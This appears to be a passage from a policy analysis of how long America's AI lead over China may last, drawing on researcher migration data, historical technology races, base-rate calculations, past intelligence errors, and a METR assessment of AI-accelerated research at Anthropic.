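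Of the DeepSeek authors who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China. The apparent conflict with Sheehan and Zhuang's result comes mostly from the choice of sample. Chinese researchers who settle in California rarely write papers for DeepSeek, so a sample of its authors will mainly include those who went home. The 70.3% isn't a return rate for Chinese researchers in general.

The 53.5% is more informative. American visa rules have little effect on people who never needed a visa, and their success supports the view that China could keep progressing quickly with less to copy. But foreign experience still seems to matter among the top researchers. Of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers, only ten had spent their careers entirely in China. The 80 authors who had ever held an American affiliation were also the most cited group.

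### The fall in arrivals

Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) reports that 89% fewer AI researchers and developers now move to the United States than in 2017, after a fall of 80% in the latest year. But the underlying data are for net flow, which is arrivals minus departures. Net flow peaked at 324.6 in 2022 and was 26.0 in 2025. It can fall because fewer people come or because more leave. For example, if arrivals stayed at 400, net flow would fall from 325 to 26 if departures rose from 75 to 374.

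The figures are 12-month rolling averages. If each is a monthly number, as seems likely, the country gained only about 310 people in 2025, on a stock of 220,520. The data come from Zeki, a company that identifies talent only outside China, so they probably miss much of the movement between the two countries.

Evidence on Chinese students in particular is more limited but consistent with this. A Tsinghua official estimates that about 20% of the university's engineering graduates now apply for American doctorates, down from 50% before the pandemic, according to a Financial Times report relayed in VietNamNet's *Lý do các nhà khoa học AI hàng đầu ồ ạt rời*.

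### A stock that barely moves

The stock in one year determines the stock in the next:

next year's stock = this year's stock × (1 − q) + A,

where q is the share who leave each year and A is the number who arrive. Suppose 1,000 Chinese-trained researchers work in the United States and 2.3% leave each year, as in the follow-up study. In the first case 100 new people arrive every year. In the second, arrivals drop by 80%, to 20. In the third, arrivals stay at 100 but the leaving rate doubles to 4.6%.

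| Years later | 100 arrive a year | 20 arrive a year | 100 arrive, leaving rate doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 1,077 | 997 | 1,054 |
| 2 | 1,152 | 994 | 1,106 |
| 6 | 1,436 | 983 | 1,289 |
| 10 | 1,695 | 973 | 1,441 |

After six years with few arrivals, a follow-up study would still find 87% of the original thousand researchers in place, and the total number would be down by less than 2%. But the country would have 453 fewer researchers than if people had kept coming. Doubling departures instead would reduce the number by only 147. A planner who tracked only retention would worry about a rise in departures but miss a fall in arrivals, which causes the larger loss.

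Chinese-trained newcomers in the NeurIPS data seem to be choosing the United States less often than their predecessors did. If every Chinese-trained author of 2022 had still been publishing in 2025 and nobody had moved, only about 15% of the newcomers could have been working in the United States. Many authors drop out between conferences, so the actual share is probably between 15% and 21%, compared with 32% for all Chinese-trained authors in 2022.

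*China AI Atlas*, an anonymous website in early testing, counts 1,480 people in its 2025 doctoral cohort and 164 in its 2015 cohort. Because the recent cohorts are so large, today's snapshot includes many people who haven't yet decided where to settle and may still move.

### Pay, jobs and chips

Observers disagree about pay. Qian puts salaries at Chinese laboratories at roughly an eighth of those at American ones. Damien Ma, who co-wrote the 2026 Carnegie study, says Chinese pay is now fairly close to Silicon Valley's, according to InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026). A Beijing headhunter in Mint's *China’s best and brightest tech talent is going back to China* says some clients let him match or exceed a candidate's American salary. Headhunters have a reason to overstate their offers, but the reports of low and high pay can both be true if Chinese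 companies pay most staff much less than American companies do and bid high for a few.

Those few include Wu Yonghui, who left Google for ByteDance, and Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI for Tencent. Three recruitment firms told the Financial Times that they had moved more than 30 researchers back to China in a year, up from a handful the year before. If Carnegie's sample is representative, about 3,100 Chinese-trained NeurIPS authors work in the United States, so 30 is about 1% of them.

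Frontier jobs are also scarcer in China. According to Qian, DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, and a shortage of compute leaves researchers less free to try new ideas. More chips would therefore help Chinese laboratories recruit as well as train models.

Government policy also affects where researchers move. *6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI* (Ostrovsky, 2026) describes a new $100,000 US fee on visas for foreign talent. China has introduced a visa for scientists and offers generous grants, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). But Carnegie's sample contains only 118 people who moved to China from elsewhere, against 2,300 who moved to the United States. The Business Times relays a report that Chinese authorities have advised leading AI experts since early 2025 not to travel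 to the United States. Some of the rise in the number who stay in China may therefore reflect pressure, and either government could change the flow by changing its rules.

### How long before the lead changes

A rough calculation converts the drop in arrivals into months of lead. It assumes that the 1,000 Chinese-trained researchers in the example work alongside 1,800 others, which gives them about the share they have now, and that the number of others stays constant. It also assumes that research speed rises with the square root of the number of researchers, so that 10% fewer people make progress about 5% slower, though this relationship is a guess. Under these assumptions, the drop from 100 arrivals a year to 20 sets US progress back by about 0.3 months after two years, nearly three months after six, and seven months after ten. If the missing people work in China instead, and China has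 enough chips for them, the effect on the lead roughly doubles.

Changes in talent flows therefore matter little to a slowdown of a year or two, and Qian reaches the same conclusion about pacing. They matter even less to cyber defence, which needs a lead of weeks or months with each new model. They would also have little effect on Anthropic's goal for 2028. But for strategies that need a lead into the 2030s, such as rebuilding an economy or an army around AI, a lasting fall in arrivals could erase as much as the whole seven-month lead.

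The calculation's main weakness is that it treats all researchers as equal. One of the ten people who left in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample was Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot in 2023. Three years later, Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world. A single departure can therefore matter sooner than the averages suggest, though not immediately. On the other hand, departures may matter less as laboratories use AI for more of their research.

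Changes in doctoral applications take even longer to affect the workforce. A student who turned down an American doctorate in 2026 would have finished around 2031, so the recent fall in applications from Tsinghua will mostly affect the American workforce after that.

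## Using the record of earlier technology races

Chips, copying and talent help explain the American lead in AI, but they don't show how often a country in that position stays ahead. People who turn to history often pick one or two cases. Graylin points out in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that America's nuclear monopoly lasted just four years. *Decisive Economic Advantage* opens by saying that commanding technological leads "have always eroded", citing British machinery and American semiconductors. Someone who wanted the opposite conclusion could cite microprocessors, in which American companies have led since 1971.

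A reference class is harder to slant toward a preferred conclusion. It is a set of past cases similar enough to the present one to supply a base rate, which here is the number of leads that ended divided by the total number of years that leads lasted.

### Choosing cases before looking at outcomes

The analyst should write down the rules for including a case before checking how any case turned out. For the American lead in AI, the rules might be:

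- One country had a working technology that another lacked, or it held first place in the world market.
- The other country's government or companies made a serious effort to catch up.
- The lead ends when the follower has a comparable version or takes first place.
- Leads that still stand go on the list too, as "at least" so many years.

The second rule excludes technologies that nobody was racing to control. *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, an essay on Astral Codex Ten, gives the examples of electricity, cars and computers, whose pioneers got rich without changing the balance of power. Such cases are evidence about whether a lead matters, as is Ding's work on slow adoption, but they provide little evidence about how long a contested lead lasts.

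The last rule is the easiest to break, because a lost lead makes a better story than one that lasted. Leaving out the leads that lasted can more than double the apparent rate at which leads end, as the calculation below shows.

The rules also have to separate the time a follower needs to match a fixed achievement, such as a first atomic bomb, from the time a country stays in first place while everybody keeps improving, as in memory chips. In AI, Chinese developers matched GPT-4 after 14 months, yet American developers have kept first place on Epoch's index throughout. Pacing depends on how long a follower takes to catch up, because it needs a margin of a certain size. A claim that the United States will still be ahead in 2028 is about how long it stays in first place.

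### Weapons that a rival soon matched

The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. The Soviets had help from spies, from captured German scientists and from information the Americans had published. They also knew that a bomb would work, which the Americans had not known when they started.

The Soviet Union took less time to match the American hydrogen bomb. According to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*, the first Soviet thermonuclear test came in August 1953, nine months after the first American one. But the Soviets did not test a two-stage design like the American one until November 1955, so the lead was three years if matching requires an equivalent device. Comparisons of AI models have the same difficulty, since a model can equal an older one on an index and still fail at long tasks.

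In an earlier arms race, Britain commissioned the battleship Dreadnought in December 1906, and its all-big-gun design made older battleships obsolete. Germany had a comparable ship in service by October 1909, less than three years later.

Graylin uses the American nuclear monopoly to argue that an AI lead wouldn't last. That monopoly lasted four years, more than three times as long as any American AI lead over China that Epoch has measured since 2023. A four-year AI lead would be enough for the longest slowdown Amodei has proposed, with two years to spare. The nuclear case is therefore better evidence that a monopoly eventually ends than that it ends too soon to be used.

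### Industries in which the follower took over

American companies created the market for DRAM, the standard memory chip in computers, around 1970. Japanese companies tried and failed to catch up for most of that decade. According to *Dynamic Catch-Up Strategy, Capability Expansion and Changing Windows of Opportunity* (Shin, 2015), they were catching up on the 1K chip just as the Americans moved on to the 4K, and had almost mastered the 4K when the 16K arrived.

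From 1976, Japanese companies and the government worked on the 16K DRAM chip and its successor, the 64K, at the same time. They reached the 64K in 1979, at almost the same time as the Americans. They had also concentrated on manufacturing. In a 1980 Hewlett-Packard test, 16K chips from the best of three American suppliers had six times as many errors as those from the worst of three Japanese suppliers, and the Japanese chips were cheaper. The American share of the DRAM market fell from 70% in 1978 to 20% in 1986, while Japan's rose to about 75%.

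Investment also mattered. From 1973 to 1978, Japanese chipmakers put 17.8% of their sales into new capacity and equipment, compared with 12% for American chipmakers. The Japanese companies belonged to large groups that could support them through a bad year with profits from other businesses. Most American producers sold only chips and cut back when sales fell.

South Korea then overtook Japan in turn. It produced its first DRAM in 1984, developed two later generations almost simultaneously, and became the largest maker of memory in 1999. In 1989, when Korean companies were already major producers, they still imported 97% of their equipment. They could take the lead without making their own machines because foreign suppliers were willing to sell to them.

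Chinese companies have since taken the lead in three industries that other countries developed. China passed Japan in making solar cells around 2008 and now has more than 80% of world capacity at every main stage of production. The Chinese company CATL became the largest producer of electric car batteries in 2017, ahead of Japanese and Korean rivals. BYD, which makes both batteries and cars, sold more fully electric cars than Tesla in 2025. In each industry, Chinese companies had government support and a huge home market, and in solar cells and batteries they could buy much of their early production equipment abroad.

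In all these cases the follower won by making a known product in large quantities, at lower cost. Shin measures leadership by market share, which favours that result. He notes that Toshiba was quicker than Samsung to develop new flash memory in the 2000s, but Samsung was quicker to mass-produce it and came to lead the market. China could likewise lead in the use of AI while American laboratories kept the best models.

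### Leads that lasted

China has worked on the type of jet engine that powers modern fighters since the 1980s. Gady (2019), in *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way*, interviewed two researchers who study why such efforts take so long. Mauro Gilli said China had invested more than $20 billion in the previous ten years, yet its most advanced engines still exploded in ground tests and its engineers didn't know why. China now puts its own engines in its J-20 stealth fighter, but its C919 airliner still uses Western ones.

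Stealth aircraft show a similar delay. The American F-117 entered service in 1983 and China's J-20 in 2017, a gap of 34 years if the J-20 counts as comparable. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Gilli and Gilli (2018) doubt that it does.

They argue that weapons have become so complex that imitation is much harder than it was in 1906. A modern fighter has hundreds of thousands of parts, and a tiny fault in one of them can destroy it. Their examples include cooling holes of slightly the wrong width and welds rinsed with the wrong water. Much of the knowledge needed to avoid such faults is tacit: people learn it through experience and can't fully write it down. It is also spread across thousands of specialists, so a spy who steals the drawings gets only part of it. An earlier essay on War on the Rocks quotes Ashton Carter, a former US defence secretary, and his co-writers as saying, "what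 cannot be written down can hardly be stolen."

Gilli and Gilli support the argument by comparing Germany's battleships with China's stealth fighters. China's task was easier in some respects, because it benefited from foreign investment, trade and cyber-espionage on a scale that imperial Germany never did. But they could have chosen other cases. Robert Farley, a specialist in military technology, objected in *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (The Diplomat, 2019) that governments sign treaties against the spread of weapons because technical barriers aren't high enough to stop it. Missiles, for example, have spread much more easily than stealth aircraft. Farley also thinks that export controls and the arms trade deserve more weight.

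Evidence from ordinary products points the other way. *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986* (Agarwal and Gort, 2001) examined 46 major innovations in the American economy and found that the average time before competitors began to enter the market fell from almost 33 years at the start of the twentieth century to 3.4 years for products launched between 1967 and 1986. This sample is much larger than the earlier sample of two, but the study measures when the first imitator arrived, which may be long before anyone equalled the original. Its data also end in 1986. Both findings could hold if complexity protects only the minority of products in which a small fault is disastrous.

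Lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon, belong to that minority. ASML of the Netherlands is the only company that sells machines using extreme ultraviolet light, which the most advanced chips require. Graylin thinks the controls are partly counterproductive, but he still puts Chinese chipmaking tools one to two generations behind. Lithography is a complicated example of a lasting lead, though, because the lead has changed hands twice. American companies led until the mid-1980s, when Nikon and Canon of Japan overtook them, and ASML passed the Japanese companies around 2002. Both times, the new leader came from a country that could buy parts and hire experts from the incumbent's allies, which China now cannot do.

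### What theories of catching up predict

The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron studied how Germany and Russia industrialised after Britain. He argued that latecomers have an advantage because they can build the newest and largest plants from scratch, while the leader has money tied up in old ones. To build these plants, they need institutions that can raise capital on a large scale, such as big banks or the state. He noticed that the advantage was far greater in some industries than others. German blast furnaces soon surpassed English ones, but latecomers were slow to learn to make machine tools, which required special skills.

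Applied to AI, the theory predicts that China should do best where progress depends on building large standard facilities with state support, as with solar panels, and worst where it depends on rare skill, as with jet engines. A serious weakness, as Shin points out, is that Gerschenkron derived his ideas from latecomers who succeeded, so the theory explains success better than failure.

Keun Lee and Franco Malerba tried to explain both. Lee and Malerba (2017), in *Catch-up cycles and changes in industrial leadership*, divide catching up into four stages. A latecomer enters with low costs, gains ground gradually, forges ahead, and eventually falls behind a newer rival. Low wages and steady learning can carry it through the first two stages. To forge ahead it also needs a window of opportunity, and there are three kinds:

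- A new technology can make the leader's experience less valuable, as digital television did for Japanese makers of analogue sets. Leaders often stay with the old technology because they are still better at it, a mistake that Lee and Malerba call the incumbent trap.
- Demand can change. A new group of customers may want something cheaper, or a recession may force the leader to stop investing.
- Governments can change the rules, through subsidies, protection or limits on the leading companies.

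Whether a latecomer uses a window to overtake the leader depends on how both respond. Some latecomers stall, as Ireland did in software, and some leaders adapt and keep their lead, as Japan has in cameras. Old and new leaders can also share an industry, or a former leader can regain its lead. Landini, Lee and Malerba's *A history-friendly model of the successive changes in industrial leadership* reproduced all these outcomes in a simulation by varying factors such as the size of the technological break and how strongly the leader was tied to the old method.

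An analyst can use the theory to identify which windows might open for China. A new method that needed much less compute would be a technological window, since it would reduce the value of American chips. American laboratories seem less exposed to the incumbent trap than steelmakers were, because they replace their models every few months and have little invested in any one of them. However, their investment in data centres could still expose them to it.

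A fall in AI investment might be more dangerous to the American lead. Lee and Malerba cite the argument that upturns favour incumbents and downturns favour challengers, who can buy assets cheaply while the leaders cut back. During the chip recession of 1985 and 1986, American producers reduced their investment while Japanese producers kept theirs steady. The same pattern could recur if American investors pulled back from AI while the Chinese state kept funding it.

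Pacing could open the third kind of window. Shin thinks American antitrust rules helped Japan by keeping chips off the open market if they were made by AT&T and IBM, the companies best able to finance chipmaking through a recession. A law that slowed only American AI companies would similarly restrain the strongest competitors. This comparison is a stronger argument against a long one-sided slowdown than against a short one, because Japan needed several years to take advantage of its opening.

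The theory is more useful for identifying such possibilities than for estimating how likely they are. After leadership changes hands, researchers can usually find a window that explains it, but they have no agreed way to count the windows that opened without changing who led.

### Where AI models and AI chips belong

Four features seem to distinguish the leads that lasted from those that closed quickly.

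| Technology | Tacit knowledge | Rare equipment | Ease of copying | Secrecy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Some | Reactors and uranium plants | Moderate, with help from spies | Very high | Matched in 4 years |
| Memory chips, solar cells, car batteries | Mostly in mass production | Followers could buy it | Fairly easy | Low | Followers took first place |
| Fighter engines, stealth aircraft | A great deal | Yes | Very hard | High | Lasted for decades |
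| AI models | Some, in training methods | AI chips, which China gets in limited numbers | Easy for outputs and published methods | Mixed | Matched in 4 to 14 months |
| AI chips | A great deal, in manufacturing | Lithography machines and advanced memory | Very hard | Mixed | Huawei still far behind |

Secrecy seems to matter less than the other three factors. The bomb was the most secret technology on the list, but the lead in it was much shorter than the lead in fighter engines, which air forces display publicly at air shows.

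AI models resemble the earlier technologies in which rivals caught up quickly. Rivals can distil them, and a stolen model works immediately on suitable chips, whereas a stolen engine design still has to be built. A chatbot or hacking tool can also fail far more often than a fighter engine and still be useful. Gilli and Gilli write in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that a 0.1% chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter.

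Chips resemble jet engines in that a small defect ruins them and much of the skill lies in running the factory. South Korea's success in memory chips seems to suggest that a determined follower could learn that skill within about 15 years, but South Korea bought nearly all its equipment abroad, and export controls deny China the most important machines. No country on the list took the lead in chips while also having to invent the equipment. No country has failed after decades of trying under such controls either, because controls this strict are new.

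The leads in compute and in models belong to different classes, so a single base rate for "AI" would be misleading. The compute lead belongs with the leads that lasted, and it may well hold until 2030, when Huawei's plans could start to narrow it. The model lead belongs with those that closed quickly, although it partly depends on the compute lead. The main question we can't answer from history is how much the compute lead protects the model lead, because none of the earlier technologies combined an easily copied product with such scarce equipment for making it.

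### From the cases to a base rate

For leads in a moving field, the simplest base rate is the number of leads that ended divided by the total number of years that all the leads lasted:

rate = endings / total years in first place.

Leads that haven't ended add to the total years but not to the count of endings. If leads end at a constant rate, the chance that a lead lasts another T years is e^(−rate × T).

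The ten leads below all meet the rules. Shin supplies most of the dates for memory chips and microprocessors, and the others are approximate.

| Field | Leader | Held first place | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory chips | United States | 1970 to 1980 | 10 |
| Memory chips | Japan | 1980 to 1999 | 19 |
| Memory chips | South Korea | since 1999 | 27+ |
| Microprocessors | United States | since 1971 | 55+ |
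| Lithography machines | United States | 1978 to 1985 | 7 |
| Lithography machines | Japan | 1985 to 2002 | 17 |
| Lithography machines | Netherlands | since 2002 | 24+ |
| Solar cells | Japan | 1999 to 2008 | 9 |
| Batteries for electric cars | Japan and South Korea | 2010 to 2017 | 7 |
| Electric cars | United States | 2018 to 2025 | 7 |

Seven of these ten leads ended, and together the ten lasted 182 years. Leads ended at a rate of 7/182, or 3.8% a year, which gives a 93% chance that a lead survives two more years.

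| Cases used | Endings | Years | Rate per year | Chance of lasting 2 years | Chance of lasting 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 7 | 182 | 3.8% | 93% | 83% |
| Without microprocessors | 7 | 127 | 5.5% | 90% | 76% |
| Only the seven that ended | 7 | 76 | 9.2% | 83% | 63% |
| Only the three that Chinese companies ended | 3 | 23 | 13.0% | 77% | 52% |

The third row shows that the error of leaving out survivors raises the rate from 3.8% to 9.2%. The same error is deliberate in the last row, which counts only the industries where Chinese companies won and excludes those, such as lithography, where they have tried but not yet won. The last row is still a sensible pessimistic case, because AI models are easy to copy and China is already close behind, whereas most of the ten leaders had no serious challenger in their early years.

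A fair base rate is therefore a 75% to 95% chance that the country in first place is still there two years later, and 50% to 85% after five years. Even a random sample with seven endings would leave the yearly rate of losing the lead uncertain by a factor of about two in either direction, and this sample isn't random. It contains famous technologies, it includes memory chips and lithography machines three times each, and readers will disagree about which cases are similar. Adding jet engines, with 50 years of Western leadership, would lower the yearly rate to 3.0%. The range is narrow enough to conclude that the United States will probably still have the best models in 2028, but too wide to choose between a probability of 80% and one of 90%.

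It also doesn't measure the size of the lead. A country can be ahead by only a month, which is of little use for pacing. The time followers have taken to match fixed achievements is a better guide to the margin. Followers took nine months to 34 years to match the weapons. That range is too wide to improve on the direct measurements of AI models, which Chinese developers have matched in 4 to 14 months.

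### How well analysts judged their rivals

Planners act on what they believe about their rivals, which a base rate of what happened to past leads does not show. American analysts have made large errors, both overestimating and underestimating rivals.

American analysts underestimated how soon the Soviet Union would build an atomic bomb. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) describes the first American estimate, from October 1946, which expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. Later estimates were narrower but less accurate. By July 1948, analysts considered mid-1953 the most probable date, and *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (Atomic Archive) gave mid-1950 as the earliest date that was even "remotely possible". The Soviets tested their bomb 14 months after that estimate. CIA analysts repeated the 1953 date five days before the test. According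 to the National Security Archive, they repeated it again in September, after the test and three days before President Truman announced it.

The main cause was a mistaken belief about the supply of one scarce input, uranium. Prewar geological surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had little good uranium ore, and the United States and Britain had bought up foreign supplies and restricted exports of equipment. The analysts assumed that these measures were working, but the Soviets had found ore in the Urals and managed with material that was sometimes only 1% to 2% uranium.

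There was evidence of this at the time. A source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in East Germany, reported that it was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when the United States produced three to five tons a year. The only use for that much calcium of such purity was making uranium metal. The analysts calculated that it could supply two large reactors, but concluded that the reactors couldn't be running because the ore didn't exist. They also used the American timetable as their model, although the Soviets had spies and knew that a bomb was possible.

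A similar mistake in AI would be to count China's chips, calculate that its laboratories must be a year behind, and explain away any model that is closer than that. The models are comparable to the calcium because they are direct evidence of what Chinese laboratories can do with the chips they have. This is a reason to trust a measured lag of 2 to 6 months over the 7 to 15 months predicted from compute alone.

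The missile gap was an error in the other direction, an overestimate of Soviet strength. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, American intelligence warned that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles ready by mid-1960 or mid-1961. According to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), an estimate from February 1960 projected 140 to 200 launchers for mid-1961, and one from September 1961 put the number at 10 to 25, which later turned out to be slightly too high. The United States had been ahead all along, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*.

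Here the analysts had good evidence about missile tests but very little about production. They assumed that the Soviets would build as many missiles as they could, because missiles seemed so valuable. But Soviet leaders had decided in 1958 to build only a few of the clumsy first model and wait for a better one. When searches found no missile sites, the analysts concluded that some might still exist. That was reasonable at first, but became less so as more searches found nothing.

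Several people also gained from high estimates of Soviet missiles. The Air Force, which wanted more American missiles, usually gave the highest estimate, and John F. Kennedy used the gap in his campaign for president. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and told his son that the important thing was for Americans to believe in Soviet power. American companies that want chip controls and Chinese companies have similar reasons to promote high estimates of Chinese AI.

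Japan's Fifth Generation project caused a similar alarm about computing. In 1982 the Japanese government began a ten-year programme to build computers that could reason. American companies formed a research consortium in response, and the Defense Department began a large programme of its own. Garvey (2020), in *"AI for Social Good" and the First AI Arms Race*, calls the result the first AI arms race between the United States and a rising Asian power. By June 1992 Japan had spent about $400 million and missed many of its goals, and it offered the software free to anyone, according to a New York Times report reprinted in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*.

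Japan's Fifth Generation project employed only around 100 engineers, according to Ishikawa's *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (1993). Its planners chose specialised machines and a logic-based programming language, and kept to that plan while the industry went in another direction. American observers had treated the project's announced goals as a forecast. They had also just watched Japan win in memory chips, and probably expected it to win again in a field where mass production mattered much less.

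These three cases are famous because analysts got them wrong, so they can't show how often analysts are wrong. They do suggest a few checks on any estimate of a rival. An analyst who concludes that China is far behind should ask whether the conclusion depends on one scarce input, as it did with uranium. One who concludes that China is about to overtake should ask whether the evidence is what China has done or what it has announced. In both cases it helps to write down what finding would change the estimate, because analysts kept their earlier estimates for a year or more after they knew about the calcium shipments and the missing missile sites.

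## Forecasting whether the lead will last

Earlier technology races suggest a 75% to 95% chance that the United States will still have the best AI models in two years. Most strategies also need the lead to stay above a certain size for the whole period. A company that slows down in the eighth month gets no help from a lead that disappears in the ninth, even if it returns in the twentieth.

A forecast for a whole period depends on the trend in the gap, and there are three broad hypotheses about it:

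- Chinese laboratories cover each stretch of progress about as fast as American ones did, so the lag moves up and down around a steady level (tracking).
- They cover it faster, so the lag shrinks towards zero (closing).
- They cover it more slowly, so the lag grows (widening).

One strong Chinese release, or one bad half-year, can happen under any of the three.

Tracking is a natural starting point because it has already held up through one American speed-up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared and American laboratories turned to reinforcement learning. Chinese laboratories would have fallen further and further behind if they had kept to their old pace. Instead, the longest lag on record, 14 months, ended in May 2024, and no lag in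 the following year and a half came close to it. In Epoch AI's data, the best Chinese score rose by about six points in the six months after DeepSeek's R1, roughly the American pace. But the American speed-up came from methods that others could copy, and Chinese laboratories might be left behind by one that depends on something private.

### Why the gap might close

In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT gave a theoretical reason to expect the performance of leading and trailing models to converge. They compared a leader that spends more on training every year with a developer whose budget never grows. Better algorithms and cheaper chips keep raising even the second developer's effective compute. Each further increase in compute reduces a model's loss, its error in predicting text, by less than the one before. The leader nears the lowest achievable loss first and then has little left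 to gain, while the other developer continues to catch up.

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, write the gap in loss as

gap = A × (S^t × C)^(−α) − A × ((S × I)^t × C)^(−α).

C is the effective compute both start with, S is the yearly growth they share, I is the extra yearly growth from the leader's rising spending, and t is the number of years. The constants A and α describe how quickly loss falls with compute. Under one widely used estimate, halving the loss takes about 90 times as much compute.

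Suppose S is 6 and I is 4, which together give the 24-fold yearly growth used earlier to convert compute into months. The results are:

| Years after an equal start | Gap in loss (% of starting loss) | Lag of the fixed-budget developer (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 5 |
| 2 | 20 | 10 |
| 3 | 21 | 16 |
| 5 | 17 | 26 |
| 10 | 6 | 52 |

The gap in loss grows for almost three years before it begins to shrink, so this argument is of little use to a planner worried about the next two years. The fixed-budget developer's lag in months grows every year, even though the difference in loss eventually becomes too small to notice. The theory therefore predicts that a lag will matter less on some measures, which is a different claim from the closing hypothesis.

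China's compute budget isn't fixed either. If Chinese compute grew as fast as American compute, the gap in loss would start shrinking immediately while the lag in time stayed the same, just as the gap between two test scores shrinks as both approach 100%.

In the 2026 paper, Fogelson and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the 2025 argument, examine this dependence on the measure. They prove that the gap eventually closes on any measure with a ceiling, such as a test on which nobody can score above 100%. On a measure without a ceiling, the gap usually persists or grows. The exceptions are measures that rise extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

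A lead can shrink on one measure while growing on another. Suppose the leader makes a mistake on 0.5% of steps and the follower on 1%, so they complete a ten-step task about 95% and 90% of the time. If both error rates fall tenfold, the success rates rise to 99.5% and 99.0%, and the gap shrinks from five points to half a point. But the length of task that a model completes half the time is about 0.69 divided by its error rate. That length rises from 139 steps to 1,386 for the leader and from 69 to 693 for the follower, so the gap on this measure grows tenfold.

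Fogelson and colleagues conclude that export controls, by limiting a rival's compute, can hold it back permanently only where performance has no upper limit. Elsewhere, they only delay it. In hacking, for example, a follower will eventually reach the limit on how reliably a known software flaw can be reproduced, but there is no limit on how many targets an attacker can handle at once. In a contest where the best model takes everything, even a tiny lead is enough to win, whether or not performance has a limit.

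The choice of measure may soon have political consequences. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed log-perplexity, which is the same as loss, as a common measure for the industry. Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's own chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. The two models are 26 points apart on the ECI. Judged by log-perplexity, a Chinese laboratory that had only matched GPT-4 would have looked almost level with OpenAI at the end of 2025.

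The lag itself would close only if Chinese laboratories progressed faster than American ones did at the same stage. The best evidence that they might is Mozilla's finding that task length has been doubling faster for open models than for closed ones. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) also reports that Kimi K3, at its release in July, beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published and Claude Fable 5 on 12. However, Moonshot chose those benchmarks, and a model can win a third of them while still trailing by months.

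The lag would also close if American progress ran into an obstacle. In autumn 2026, METR looked for one at Anthropic and found none.

### AI that speeds up AI research

METR visited Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The report's conclusion that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before is the main evidence for the widening hypothesis.

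The estimate comes largely from Anthropic's version of the ECI, on which the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thinks AI now accounts for about 80% of the speed-up, but considers that number very uncertain and believes other causes mattered a lot in late 2025.

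Much of the evidence comes from unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three whose training ended between July and October. Including unreleased models helped raise the estimate from the 1.7 Anthropic published with its Haiku 5.5 model. Zvi concedes that, with public models alone, one could argue that Mythos was a single jump and the pace was otherwise unchanged.

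Other signs of acceleration are harder to interpret. In informal polls, staff who used Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered quickly and a company doesn't speed up as much as its individual employees do. In July, METR's Thomas Kwa tried a more objective measure, based on Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) calculated that, if the code was of similar quality, coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's output. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

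METR also lists reasons it could be wrong in either direction. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress on messier work may be slower. Anthropic's earlier pace may have been unusually low, which would exaggerate the change. But the pace could rise further as AI takes over more of the research. METR saw nothing in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the visit, and it isn't confident in that finding.

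Outsiders can't check most of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose that they depended on the removed evidence. In a statement reproduced by Chan and Huamani, Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. Anthropic had an interest in showing fast progress, which appeals to investors, because it was about to sell shares to the public, but the finding also embarrassed its chief executive, who was calling for a slowdown. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, so its judgment deserves real weight, though less than data that others could examine.

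METR didn't study Chinese laboratories, so its report doesn't establish that the lead is growing. Suppose the American lead is seven months, American laboratories speed up, and Chinese ones keep to their old pace:

| American speed-up | Catch-up time after a year (months) | Lag after a year (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 10.6 | 8.2 |
| 2 times | 19 | 9.5 |
| 3 times | 31 | 10.3 |

Even if American progress doubled in speed, the lag would grow by only two and a half months in the first year, too little to distinguish clearly from the usual variation.

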